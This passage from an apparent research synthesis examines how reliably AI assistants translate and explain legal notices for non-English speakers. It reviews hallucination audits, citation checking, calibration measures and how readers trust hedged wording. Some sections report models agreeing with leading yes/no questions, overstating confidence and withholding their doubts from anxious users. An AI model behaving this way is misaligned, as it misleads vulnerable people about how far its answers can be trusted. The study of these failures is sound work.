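These rates are less precise than they look. A stricter count, which includes only claims that the evidence contradicts, should never be higher than the general count, but for the best system it is 16.6% of answers on the civil code, against 8.3% for the general count. The rates also depend heavily on the questions. When a legal expert wrote 142 new ones, the same system hallucinated on 22.5% of those about the GDPR and 33.8% of those about the civil code. GPT-4, an older model, used a different search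 method and hallucinated on 4.2% and 8.5% of the new questions. Because Das and colleagues reused existing answers, they did not test any model newer than GPT-5.

Legal answers have improved, but the evidence doesn't support a single current hallucination rate. The results for the GPT models are compatible with hallucinations in 5% to 35% of answers, depending on the question set and the search method. Most of the answers with hallucinations contained only one.

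### Invented citations and the models that check them

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) counted more than 1,000 court filings in which lawyers or people representing themselves cited cases that don't exist. They combined their own searches with Charlotin's database and other records. The total also grows when more people use AI and when judges check more carefully, so it is not an error rate.

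The Princeton researchers gave 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, two databases of US court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024, but rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

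The results are relevant to a tenant with a free account because all eight models had been the default for people using ChatGPT without paying. Liu and colleagues did not test paid models, so the study doesn't measure how much better a subscriber's answers would be. In a blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they suggest that providers could automatically switch to a more advanced model for high-stakes legal questions. That would help the tenant more than a general warning, since the tenant wouldn't have to do anything.

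The count also leaves out citations of real sources that do not support the claim, which is the error that would worry a tenant most. The 6.57% is therefore a minimum error rate for the citations in that experiment. However, the requests were for court documents full of case law, while a tenant who wants to know the payment deadline needs only one or two statutes.

Newer models also cite less familiar cases. Courts had cited the typical case from a GPT-3.5 model more than 500 times, but the figure fell as low as 105 for GPT-4o. A less famous case may suit the argument better, but it is harder to verify because free databases are less likely to have it, and some opinions are available only through paid services. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so there is more to check.

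One remedy is to have another model check the citations. Liu and colleagues built a test for this, LePhantomCite, with 1,300 short passages. A thousand came from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. They changed references to point to cases that don't exist, swapped case names, altered page numbers, replaced words in quotations and misstated what a court had decided. The other 300 were language models' statements about what real cases had decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

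GPT-5, with access to legal databases and web search, found 84.4% of the errors in the test portion. Without those tools, it found 58.2%. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found 62.8% of the errors when running Opus 4.8, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Documents with fewer errors than these test passages would probably produce a larger share of false alarms.

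GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers, so more reasoning would not have helped. The test also included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinations, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) makes the same point about audits in general: the hallucination rate researchers report depends on the coverage of the database they check against. An assistant that checks its own citations should therefore distinguish between "this source contradicts the claim" and "I could not find this source". For the tenant, section 1161 is easy to find and free to read, but it is in English, which affects how an assistant should cite it.

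### When the answer depends on the wording of the question

An assistant may be given the right rule and still apply it inconsistently. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a driver is insured for damage to "car accessories (while in or on the car)" and a satellite navigation device breaks in an accident. The models had to decide whether ordinary English speakers would say the policy covered the loss.

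The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways without changing the facts or the policy. They changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", asked whether the person was *not* covered or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and offered the two answers as options A and B in either order. They tested 15 models on every version, including GPT-4 and several sizes of Llama.

Of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute, only nine produced the same conclusion under all nine wordings. With the plainest wording, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes. Changing the statement from "is covered" to "is not covered" changed the share of disputes in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama found coverage by 44 percentage points.

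Complete agreement across nine wordings is a demanding standard, especially since one of them is a question about whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, which would confuse many people too. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes, so it was much steadier than the headline figure suggests. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases.

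Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with about 30 human answers per dispute. GPT-4 came closest. Its answers to the plainest question could predict the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered".

These were older models, and most had received little of the training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes early results from a follow-up in which the best commercial models were less sensitive to wording than small ones, but could still give an implausible answer when someone demanded a yes or a no. The 44-point swing is therefore a poor guide to current assistants, but the risk has probably not disappeared.

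People who are worried about a letter often ask yes-or-no questions. The tenant might ask "Do I have until Wednesday?" or "Do I have to be out by Monday?", and an assistant that tends to agree could say yes to both. It is safer for the assistant to work out the date from the rule and the day of receipt before answering.

A consistent answer can also be wrong, or only one of two reasonable ones. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same Thai bar exam answers. Where the regulations did not address an issue, two examiners read the question one way and the third another, but 22 of the 26 models matched or came close to the majority's position. So a tenant who gets the same answer from a second assistant may have learned very little about whether another reading exists. This matters most for ambiguous words like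 "biweekly".

### When the question contains a mistake

An assistant can also go wrong by accepting a false premise in the question. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that this is a particular danger for people without a lawyer, who use everyday words for legal ideas and often start from popular misconceptions. According to the paper, the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely one, is that a model builds its answer on the mistaken premise.

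The audits disagree about how often a false premise in a question leads to an error. Magesh and colleagues found that accuracy was highest on their false-premise questions. One asked for a case in which a pedestrian was guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels, and a premise that absurd may be easier to reject. Das and colleagues used more believable premises, such as a supposed duty to submit certain assessments to a public registry. On their expert-written GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated on 30.8% of those with a false premise and 15.6% of the general ones. Only 26 questions had false premises, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

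A translation error can lead someone who can't read the document to ask a question based on a false premise. If the assistant translates "quit the premises" as "cancel the lease", the tenant may ask how to write a cancellation letter. Every statement in the answer could be correct for a tenant who wanted to cancel, so an auditor who saw only the question and the answer would find nothing wrong.

The assistant can reduce this risk by rereading the source text for each new question instead of relying on its earlier translation. It would then have another chance to see that the English notice does not ask for a letter.

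### What the audits leave out

Most of these questions came from experts, and even those meant to represent ordinary people are precisely worded. Das and colleagues' examples of questions from citizens include one about the minimum age at which a child's consent is valid under the GDPR. Someone who cannot read a document is more likely to send a photo of it and ask "What do I do?"

The grading also suits lawyers better than tenants. Magesh and colleagues counted a partly complete answer as correct if everything in it was true. "You have three days, not counting weekends" would count as correct, although a tenant with a court holiday coming up needs to know about holidays as well. "When did you receive this?" is the best first response to this notice, but it would probably be graded as incomplete. A wrong year for a court case and a wrong date for paying the rent would each count as one hallucination,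 although only the wrong rent date is a critical error.

The biggest gap in these audits is that none tested questions in one language about a document in another, which is what the tenant always asks. Magesh and colleagues used English questions about US law, and a lawyer who doubted an answer could open the source and read it. Liu and colleagues also worked in English, as did Purushothama and colleagues. Das and colleagues asked about an English text in English and a French text in French.

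The rates for English may not apply to explanations in Spanish. The assistant has to interpret an English notice under English-language statutes and explain the result in Spanish, which has no exact equivalent for a term such as "unlawful detainer". It could do this as well as it answers in English, or it could leave out a condition.

An audit could measure this. Researchers would collect a few hundred real notices from several states and have lawyers work out in advance what each one requires and by when. They would then ask the assistant about each notice in English, in Spanish with the original English notice, and in Spanish with a professional translation, and have bilingual lawyers grade the answers. If the assistant's Spanish answers were worse with the English notice than with the translation, it probably misread the notice. If they were equally bad with both but its English answers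 were good, the problem would lie in explaining the law in Spanish. Graders would be hardest to find for languages such as Somali, and *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* notes that checking by legal experts does not scale to languages with few resources.

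## How an assistant can estimate its own reliability

An audit measures how often an assistant is right across hundreds of notices. To judge its reliability on the tenant's notice, the assistant needs a separate estimate for each thing it tells the tenant, such as what "quit" means or on which day the three days end. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a study of when a small language model should pass a question to a larger one, cites a survey that sorts the ways of getting such an estimate into four groups. A system can use the probabilities that the model computes while writing, compare several answers to the same question, have the model evaluate its own answer, or ask it to state its confidence. There are also separate models built only to score translations.

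### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the source text and what it has written so far. Software can record the probability of the token the model chose. A low value means the model also gave substantial probability to other tokens.

In the tenant's notice, the model would probably give "$1,800" a probability close to 100%, because it only has to copy it. Its translation of "quit" could get a much lower probability and still be right. For example, it might give *desalojar* 50% and *desocupar* 45%, although both are correct. A high probability for a wrong translation is more dangerous. The model might give 97% to a Spanish word for "every two weeks" because that is how it usually translates "biweekly", but the landlord could have meant twice a week.

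Sible and Chiang (2025), in *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, measured how well low token probabilities identify mistranslated words. They translated English into German with their own system and compared the probabilities with the errors GPT-4o marked using a reference translation. In one case, the system translated "Greenland sharks swim leisurely" into German that means "Greenland swims rapidly".

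The best F1 score for token probabilities was 0.12 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A method that found half the errors and raised 14 false alarms for every correct flag would score about 0.12.

Sible and Chiang's own method makes tiny changes to the model's internal representation of one source word and measures how much the probability of the whole translation changes. It scored 0.19, which is an improvement, but most of its warnings would still be false alarms if it were set to catch a useful share of the errors. A large assistant may do better, because these scores come from a dedicated translation system and the researchers also had to match each German word to an English one, which adds errors. Their tool is also for senders, who can reword a highlighted English word, an option the tenant doesn't have.

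### Agreement among repeated translations

The assistant can translate the same sentence several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measure how many versions agree. This method needs only the source sentence, but it also needs a way to group versions that mean the same thing. For example, *desalojar* and *desocupar* (both "vacate") should count as one answer and *renunciar* ("give up") as another. A second call to a model can make that comparison, but this takes more compute.

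Grouping answers by meaning removes the problem with synonyms, and the method works for explanations too. If the assistant works out the deadline for the Friday notice ten times and gets Wednesday six times, Monday three times and Sunday once, it should go back to the statute before giving the tenant a date.

Agreement between translations is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error. A model that has learned an outdated rule may give the same wrong date all ten times. Separate systems can also make the same error, as the three that mistranslated the sentence about the nurses did. If nine of ten translations have "every two weeks", the model produced that reading 90% of the time, which isn't the same as a 90% probability that the landlord meant it.

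### Asking for a percentage

An easier method is to ask the model how sure it is. The model generates a number from the conversation in the same way as any other text, so the number need not match its token probabilities or its past accuracy. According to research reviewed in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, language models can evaluate their own answers to some extent, but this ability doesn't carry over reliably from one task to another. A model's percentages may be accurate for general knowledge questions but wrong for leases.

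The request should be about one statement the tenant will act on, as in "How sure are you that the last day to pay is Wednesday?", rather than the whole translation. It also helps to ask what facts could change the answer, because the reply may reveal that the assistant doesn't know when the tenant received the notice.

### Quality estimation

Quality estimation scores a translation without comparing it with a human translation. The best-known models belong to the COMET family, from the translation company Unbabel. Some COMET models need a human translation, but others, such as CometKiwi, take only the source text and the machine's translation. A multilingual network turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their content. Further layers, trained on translations that people had graded, convert these numbers into a single score. xCOMET, a later version, can also mark the words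 that seem wrong and rate how serious each error is.

For the first sentence of the notice, such a model might return 0.85. This score predicts roughly how a human grader would rate the translation, not the chance that it is correct, so a developer has to find out how often sentences with that score contain critical errors.

Like the similarity scores that Anyaegbuna and colleagues used, a quality estimation score may hardly change if "three days" becomes "thirteen days". Quality estimation models also work on short passages, so they can't detect that page 9 of a lease contradicts the translation of page 2. They are trained on human grades, which are scarce for languages such as Somali. They don't assess the explanation either, so a perfect translation keeps its high score even if the assistant then tells the tenant the wrong day.

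### A second model as judge

Another language model can compare the source text with the translation and describe any errors in words. Unlike a COMET model, it can also check the explanation. However, it is hard to know how far to trust its judgments.

*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used 199 Bangladesh bar exam questions in Bangla and in an English translation by Claude Sonnet 4.5. No legal expert reviewed the English, so the researchers had two Google models audit it. Each model saw both versions of a question and rated the translation problems as none, minor, major or critical. It also reported whether the official answer was still correct and whether the translation preserved the legal terms. The researchers counted a major or critical rating as a flag.

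Gemini 3.6 Flash flagged 25 of 177 translated questions (14.1%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite flagged 3 of 176 (1.7%). Someone relying on Flash-Lite would have thought the translation was almost free of errors, but with 3.6 Flash they would have sent one question in seven back for correction.

The researchers had also planted errors in 16 other questions by swapping or replacing answer options. Gemini 3.6 Flash caught all 16, and Flash-Lite caught only three. This partly explains the disagreement. At that rate, Flash-Lite's three flags are about what one would expect from 16 real errors, which is not so far from 25.

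But the 25 flags could also be false alarms. The researchers made legally harmless edits to six more questions, and 3.6 Flash flagged one of them. A false alarm rate of one in six would produce more than 25 flags in 177 error-free questions.

Another result suggests that the flags weren't random. When the researchers restored the altered questions and ran the audit on all 199, 3.6 Flash flagged 29 questions from the 2022 exam and none of the 100 from 2023. Something about the 2022 questions caused the flags, perhaps worse translations or a different layout. A lawyer who reads both languages could identify the cause, but the two judges can't.

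Anyone using a model as a judge should first test it on planted errors, as Mahadi and colleagues did, because the results show how much its approval lowers the risk of an error. Suppose that ten of 100 translated letters contain a critical error. A judge that catches three of every 16 errors and raises no false alarms would pass about 98 letters, eight of them with an error. Its approval lowers the risk only from 10% to about 8%. A judge that catches nine of the ten errors and wrongly flags 15 of the 90 sound letters would pass 76, only one of them with an error. Its approval lowers the risk to about 1%, although 15 of the 24 letters it flags are fine.

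### Measuring calibration

All of these signals produce numbers, which a developer can check against a batch of statements with known answers. Two common measures are expected calibration error and the Brier score.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the statements into groups, or "bins", with similar confidence. For each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of statements that were right. It then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

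> ECE = sum over bins of (statements in bin ÷ all statements) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score works on single statements. It takes the difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right statement and 0 for a wrong one, squares it, and averages the squares:

> Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Both are 0 for an assistant that is always right and always certain.

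Suppose an assistant makes ten statements about official letters. It gives five of them 90% confidence, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 60%, and two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half of the statements, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

For the Brier score, each right statement at 90% contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 60%, each right statement contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The total is 0.04 + 0.81 + 0.32 + 1.08 = 2.25, and dividing by the ten statements gives a score of 0.225.

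The table compares this with two other ways of stating confidence in the same ten statements. It also includes AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct statement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five statements, 60% for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
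| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five statements, 40% for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

If six of an assistant's ten statements are right, giving every statement 60% confidence produces a perfect expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier score penalizes this slightly, and AUROC shows clearly that the uniform figure doesn't separate right statements from wrong ones. If the assistant instead gave 90% to five statements, four of them right, and 60% to the other five, two of them right, changing those figures to 80% and 40% would remove the calibration error without changing which statements look safer.

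None of these measures reflects harm, so a developer should compute them separately for deadlines, amounts and instructions. Ten statements are also far too few in practice, because one more error would change the result a lot.

### Calibration across languages

An assistant whose confidence is accurate in English can be badly calibrated in other languages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of fairly small open models on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. On one of their two question sets, LLaMA3's expected calibration error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in 14 other languages. Even in Spanish, it was 18.2%.

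The direction of the error varied by model. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. So a developer can't correct the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from the confidence of every non-English answer. Qwen3, whose training text covered 119 languages, had nearly the same error in English (12.1%) as in other languages (13.7%).

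LLaMA3's results in Yoruba show why ECE is not enough. Its ECE was only 8.2%, much better than in Spanish, but it answered just 27.4% of the four-option questions correctly, and guessing would get 25%. The ECE was low mainly because the model had low confidence in answers that were little better than guesses. Its AUROC was 58%, against 80% in English.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, for most languages other than English, probabilities taken from a somewhat earlier layer of a model were better calibrated than those from the last layer. Developers could use these earlier probabilities, but they would need access to the model's internal layers.

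For *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 "decision models" in November, using the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Decision models are language models that developers have trained further to return a probability for each possible answer. On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower, so the models were more overconfident in the other languages.

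The last column of the table shows how this affects a confidence cutoff. For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest cutoff at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied it to the other languages.

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% |
| Vietnamese | −2.6 | −1.4 | 93.3% |
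| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

An assistant that used such a cutoff to decide when to send people to a human translator would let through twice as many errors in Tamil as in English. Raising the cutoff until 95% of the accepted Tamil answers were right meant accepting only 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil, where AUROC fell from 89.5% to 85.3%. Moving the cutoff can't fix that.

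Calibrating each language separately takes comparatively little data. Using 50 questions with known answers per language raised the average accuracy of accepted answers to 93.7%, and using 500 raised it to 94.9%. The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. Fitting the factor for each language lowered the ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English factor overcorrected and left the models underconfident by 2.1 points.

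A language's average score can hide large differences between models. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. A high rank on a mostly English leaderboard was only a moderately reliable sign of a high rank across the 14 languages.

Accuracy also depended on the type of question. The models identified the topic of a text about as accurately in other languages as in English, but their accuracy fell by 9.8 points when they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. An assistant may therefore be right that a Tamil letter is about rent and still be overconfident about what the letter requires.

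Du and colleagues found that using a language model to translate the English questions for such a test into a new language inflates the scores. On one set of reading questions, the models got 94.1% right in the human translations and 97.7% in translations by a language model. Real letters are written by people, so the lower figure is likely to be the better guide.

These studies used multiple-choice questions, each entirely in one language, and the models did not have to translate anything. The results for Tamil come closest to the case of an English speaker with a Tamil lease. They are less relevant to the tenant, who has a notice in English and needs the answer in Spanish. Du and colleagues did not test Somali or Haitian Creole, and there is no good reason to expect better results in those languages than in Tamil.

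### How often models guess

An assistant also has to recognize when it has no basis for an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Models answer from memory and lose points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000, including questions on law and health.

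Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that when the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer half of the time, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are for the maximum effort setting.

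Someone who can't check a model's answers needs to know what share of them are wrong, which also depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly. Carbon got 58% of the questions right and, given its rate of 11%, about 5% wrong. Judging from its overall score, Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Excluding partial answers, around one in 14 of Carbon's answers was wrong, compared with one in five of Opus 5.5's. A person who acted on every answer would therefore have made more mistakes with Opus 5.5, even though it got more questions right.

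These rates are only indirect evidence of how reliably the assistant will handle the tenant's notice. It can translate the notice without recalling facts, because the words are on the page. The rates are more relevant to the explanation if the assistant answers from memory instead of looking up section 1161. Even then, the test doesn't measure how the same model behaves in Spanish. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the wider set of tests that includes this one as primarily in English.

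GDP.pdf, a test in the same set, is closer to reading a document. It gives a model a long professional PDF and a task, and the answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion on a list. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Carbon passed 28.4% of the time and that Gemini 4 Neon, at its high effort setting, passed 33.4%, about as good as any model so far. A tenant asking about a one-page notice should expect fewer wrong answers than these failure rates suggest, because the notice is much easier than these documents and one missed detail is enough to fail a task. But Carbon rarely guesses about facts and still failed most of these tasks, so a low hallucination rate is not evidence that a model reads documents carefully.

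### How doubt adds up

The tenant acts on the whole answer, which is right only if every step is right. Suppose the assistant has a 98% chance of reading the photo correctly, a 95% chance of translating it correctly and an 85% chance of explaining it correctly. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.85, or about 79%. More than one answer in five would contain an error, although the least reliable step fails only 15% of the time.

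The same calculation shows which step to improve. Reading the photo perfectly would raise the total only to 81%, while an explanation that was right 95% of the time would raise it to 88%. Looking up the rule for counting days would therefore help this tenant more than a sharper photo would.

The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of statements, as when an assistant explains a long lease. If an answer contains ten statements, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, all ten are right about 82% of the time. An assistant that reports "98% sure" after each statement would be well calibrated, but the reader could easily think the whole answer is 98% likely to be right.

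In practice, errors are not independent. A blurred photo can spoil several statements at once, so errors tend to fall in the same answers. The share of answers free of errors would be 98% if errors always occurred together and 80% if no answer contained more than one. The 82% from multiplication is therefore close to the worst case, and clustering makes a fully correct answer more likely than that.

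However, clustering is a serious problem for checking. Suppose 5% of translations contain a critical error and a checker catches 90% of them. The checker would miss an error in 0.5% of translations. But if the checker is the same model, it may misread the sentence in the same way. If it catches only 20% of the errors, 4% of translations still have one. An assistant that assumed the checker's mistakes were independent of the translator's would report 99.5% confidence when the correct figure was 96%.

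One model's errors are correlated across steps because it has the same training and works from the same photo at every step. Its translation also stays in the conversation, so the explanation and the check may build on it without returning to the source text. If glare makes $300 look like $800 in the photo of the notice, $800 may appear in the translation, the explanation and the check.

Arithmetic would catch that mistake, because six payments of $800 come to $4,800 and the notice is for $1,800. A check is most useful when it depends on something the original answer didn't. An ordinary program can compare the numbers in the two texts. The assistant can start a new conversation that contains only the photo, or use a model from another developer, as Mahadi and colleagues did. Models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence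 than agreement between two people who worked separately.

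## Wording doubt so that readers act on it correctly

Suppose the assistant correctly estimates an 85% chance that the tenant's last day to pay is Wednesday. If it writes "probably Wednesday", the tenant might take that as nearly certain, as little better than a guess, or as a polite way of saying "Wednesday". Calibration doesn't cover how the reader interprets the wording and acts on it. To test that, researchers have to look at what people do after they read a phrase.

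### The same hedge in different languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied the wording that models use and how people respond to it in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They put the same 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models rarely express confidence unless a prompt asks for it, so each prompt included ten sample answers, five worded with certainty and five with doubt, using phrases that crowdworkers had suggested for each language.

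Three annotators per language then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak ("I think"), moderate ("It is most likely") or strong ("I am 100% sure it is"). Their agreement was only fair to moderate, and lowest in Mandarin.

Across the five languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. Its strong wording was still informative in English, where it got about 19% of all questions wrong but only 11% of those it answered in strong terms. When the larger Llama model used strong wording in German, its answers were no more likely to be right. About 66% of them were wrong, the same as for its German answers overall.

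The models' phrasing roughly followed the norms of each language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak. Strong phrases made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Japanese readers might therefore seem the best protected.

The second experiment tested this with 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Everyone saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. A typical item asked for the capital of Kiribati and showed only the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's...". From that wording alone, people chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The experiment left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it.

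| Language | Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | How often people relied on strong wording | Chance of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7.5% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 8.7% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 11.7% |
| Mandarin | 18% | Not tested | Not tested |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Japanese has the highest risk, nearly 1.6 times that of English. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong more often in Japanese, and people relied on strong wording more often too. The same people relied more on weak and moderate phrases in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges protected them less than an English speaker would expect. The product is useful for comparing languages, but it combines errors on exam questions with choices about geography trivia, so it doesn't predict how often someone will act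 on a wrong answer about a letter.

People relied on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on strongly worded ones. This may matter more for the tenant than the differences between languages, because an assistant normally explains a notice in plain statements. If the assistant is unsure of a statement and doesn't say so, the tenant will probably take it as certain.

### Whether newer models word doubt better

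The three models date from 2024, and current ones would get many more of these questions right, so 15% is probably too high for them. The results on readers should stay valid for longer, because what "I think" means to a Japanese speaker doesn't depend on how good the model is.

Newer research suggests that wording is still a problem. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compared language models with human data from psychology and decision research, and found that models and people attach substantially different levels of certainty to such phrases. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models hedged little, apparently because they were biased toward sounding helpful and decisive, and used hedging words inconsistently. In an older experiment, models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

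The same review describes research from 2025 in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A tenant who writes that they are terrified of losing their home could therefore learn less about the assistant's doubts than someone who asks out of curiosity.

### Choosing a phrase by its effect

An assistant that translates "I think" word for word into Japanese keeps the phrase's meaning but loses some of the warning. Rathi and colleagues explain that Japanese speakers often use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" by default, so readers have less reason to take them as signs of doubt. The force of strong wording can also change between languages, and the German bilinguals relied on it less in German than in English.

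A developer therefore needs to measure, for each phrase in each language, how often the assistant is right when it uses the phrase and how far readers trust the phrase. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* offers a method for the first measurement, VOCAL, which takes a model's answers and finds the confidence level for each phrase that best explains which answers were correct.

Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time when it writes *muy probable* ("very likely"), but Spanish-speaking readers take the phrase to mean 90%. The assistant should then use a weaker Spanish phrase for the same degree of doubt, even if "very likely" works well in English. A developer can't find the right phrase in a dictionary, because dictionaries don't record how often people act on a phrase. Rathi and colleagues did not test Spanish, so a developer can't use their results to choose the phrase for the tenant.

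### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Many assistants attach the same general warning to every answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared this with two other approaches in an experiment with 400 fluent English speakers in the United States. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They then received advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately made the advice bad about half the time and paid a small bonus for correct answers.

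One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. Another saw the same advice followed by a sentence telling them to verify it because the assistant might not know their full situation. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had given a low probability, using red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The last group saw advice without its conclusion, so they had to work out what it recommended.

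The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| General disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 37% |

Adding a disclaimer, highlighting words and leaving out the conclusion all made people less likely to follow wrong advice. The last two also seem to have made people less likely to follow correct advice, although those drops were not statistically significant. The researchers measured appropriate reliance as the ratio between following correct advice and following wrong advice, and the disclaimer did best on it. But this was the only significant result in 12 comparisons of that ratio, so it could easily be chance. None of the three changes improved the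 ratio on the jars.

The same disclaimer appeared under correct and wrong advice, so if it helped, it didn't do so by showing people which advice was wrong. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of going along with the assistant. People who stopped to think could then reread the logic question and find the flaw. The tenant can't read the notice, so the disclaimer may not help them in the same way.

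The highlighting looks more like a specific warning because it points to particular words, but it doesn't explain what is doubtful about them. A low probability may simply mean that the model was choosing between synonyms, as with *desalojar* and *desocupar*. The participants also didn't know how the researchers had chosen which words to highlight. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the unchanged version. On the logic questions, their confidence also rose more when they had made the wrong choice about the advice than when they had made the right one.

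A disclaimer can increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in one of three formats or none. Some took the AI disclaimers as a sign that the system was honest and aware of its limits, and one said this made them more confident in the information. The format did not significantly affect how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. That measure is weak, though, because people reported an average influence of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and the highest average for any format was 3.40.

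### Percentages and specific warnings

None of these experiments tested whether people act more appropriately on "85% sure" or on "I am unsure of the date in line 4", so any argument for preferring either wording has to rely on indirect evidence.

A percentage avoids the problem with translating "I think", because 85% is the same number in English, Spanish and Japanese. But the percentage is only as reliable as the assistant's estimate, and readers learn little from a model that reports about 94% whatever the quality of its reasoning.

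Even an accurate percentage doesn't tell the tenant what they most need to know, which is whether the deadline could be earlier than the assistant says. An assistant might be 85% sure that the deadline is Wednesday whether the other possibility is Tuesday or Thursday. A tenant who pays on Wednesday has a day to spare if the deadline is Thursday, but has missed it if it is Tuesday.

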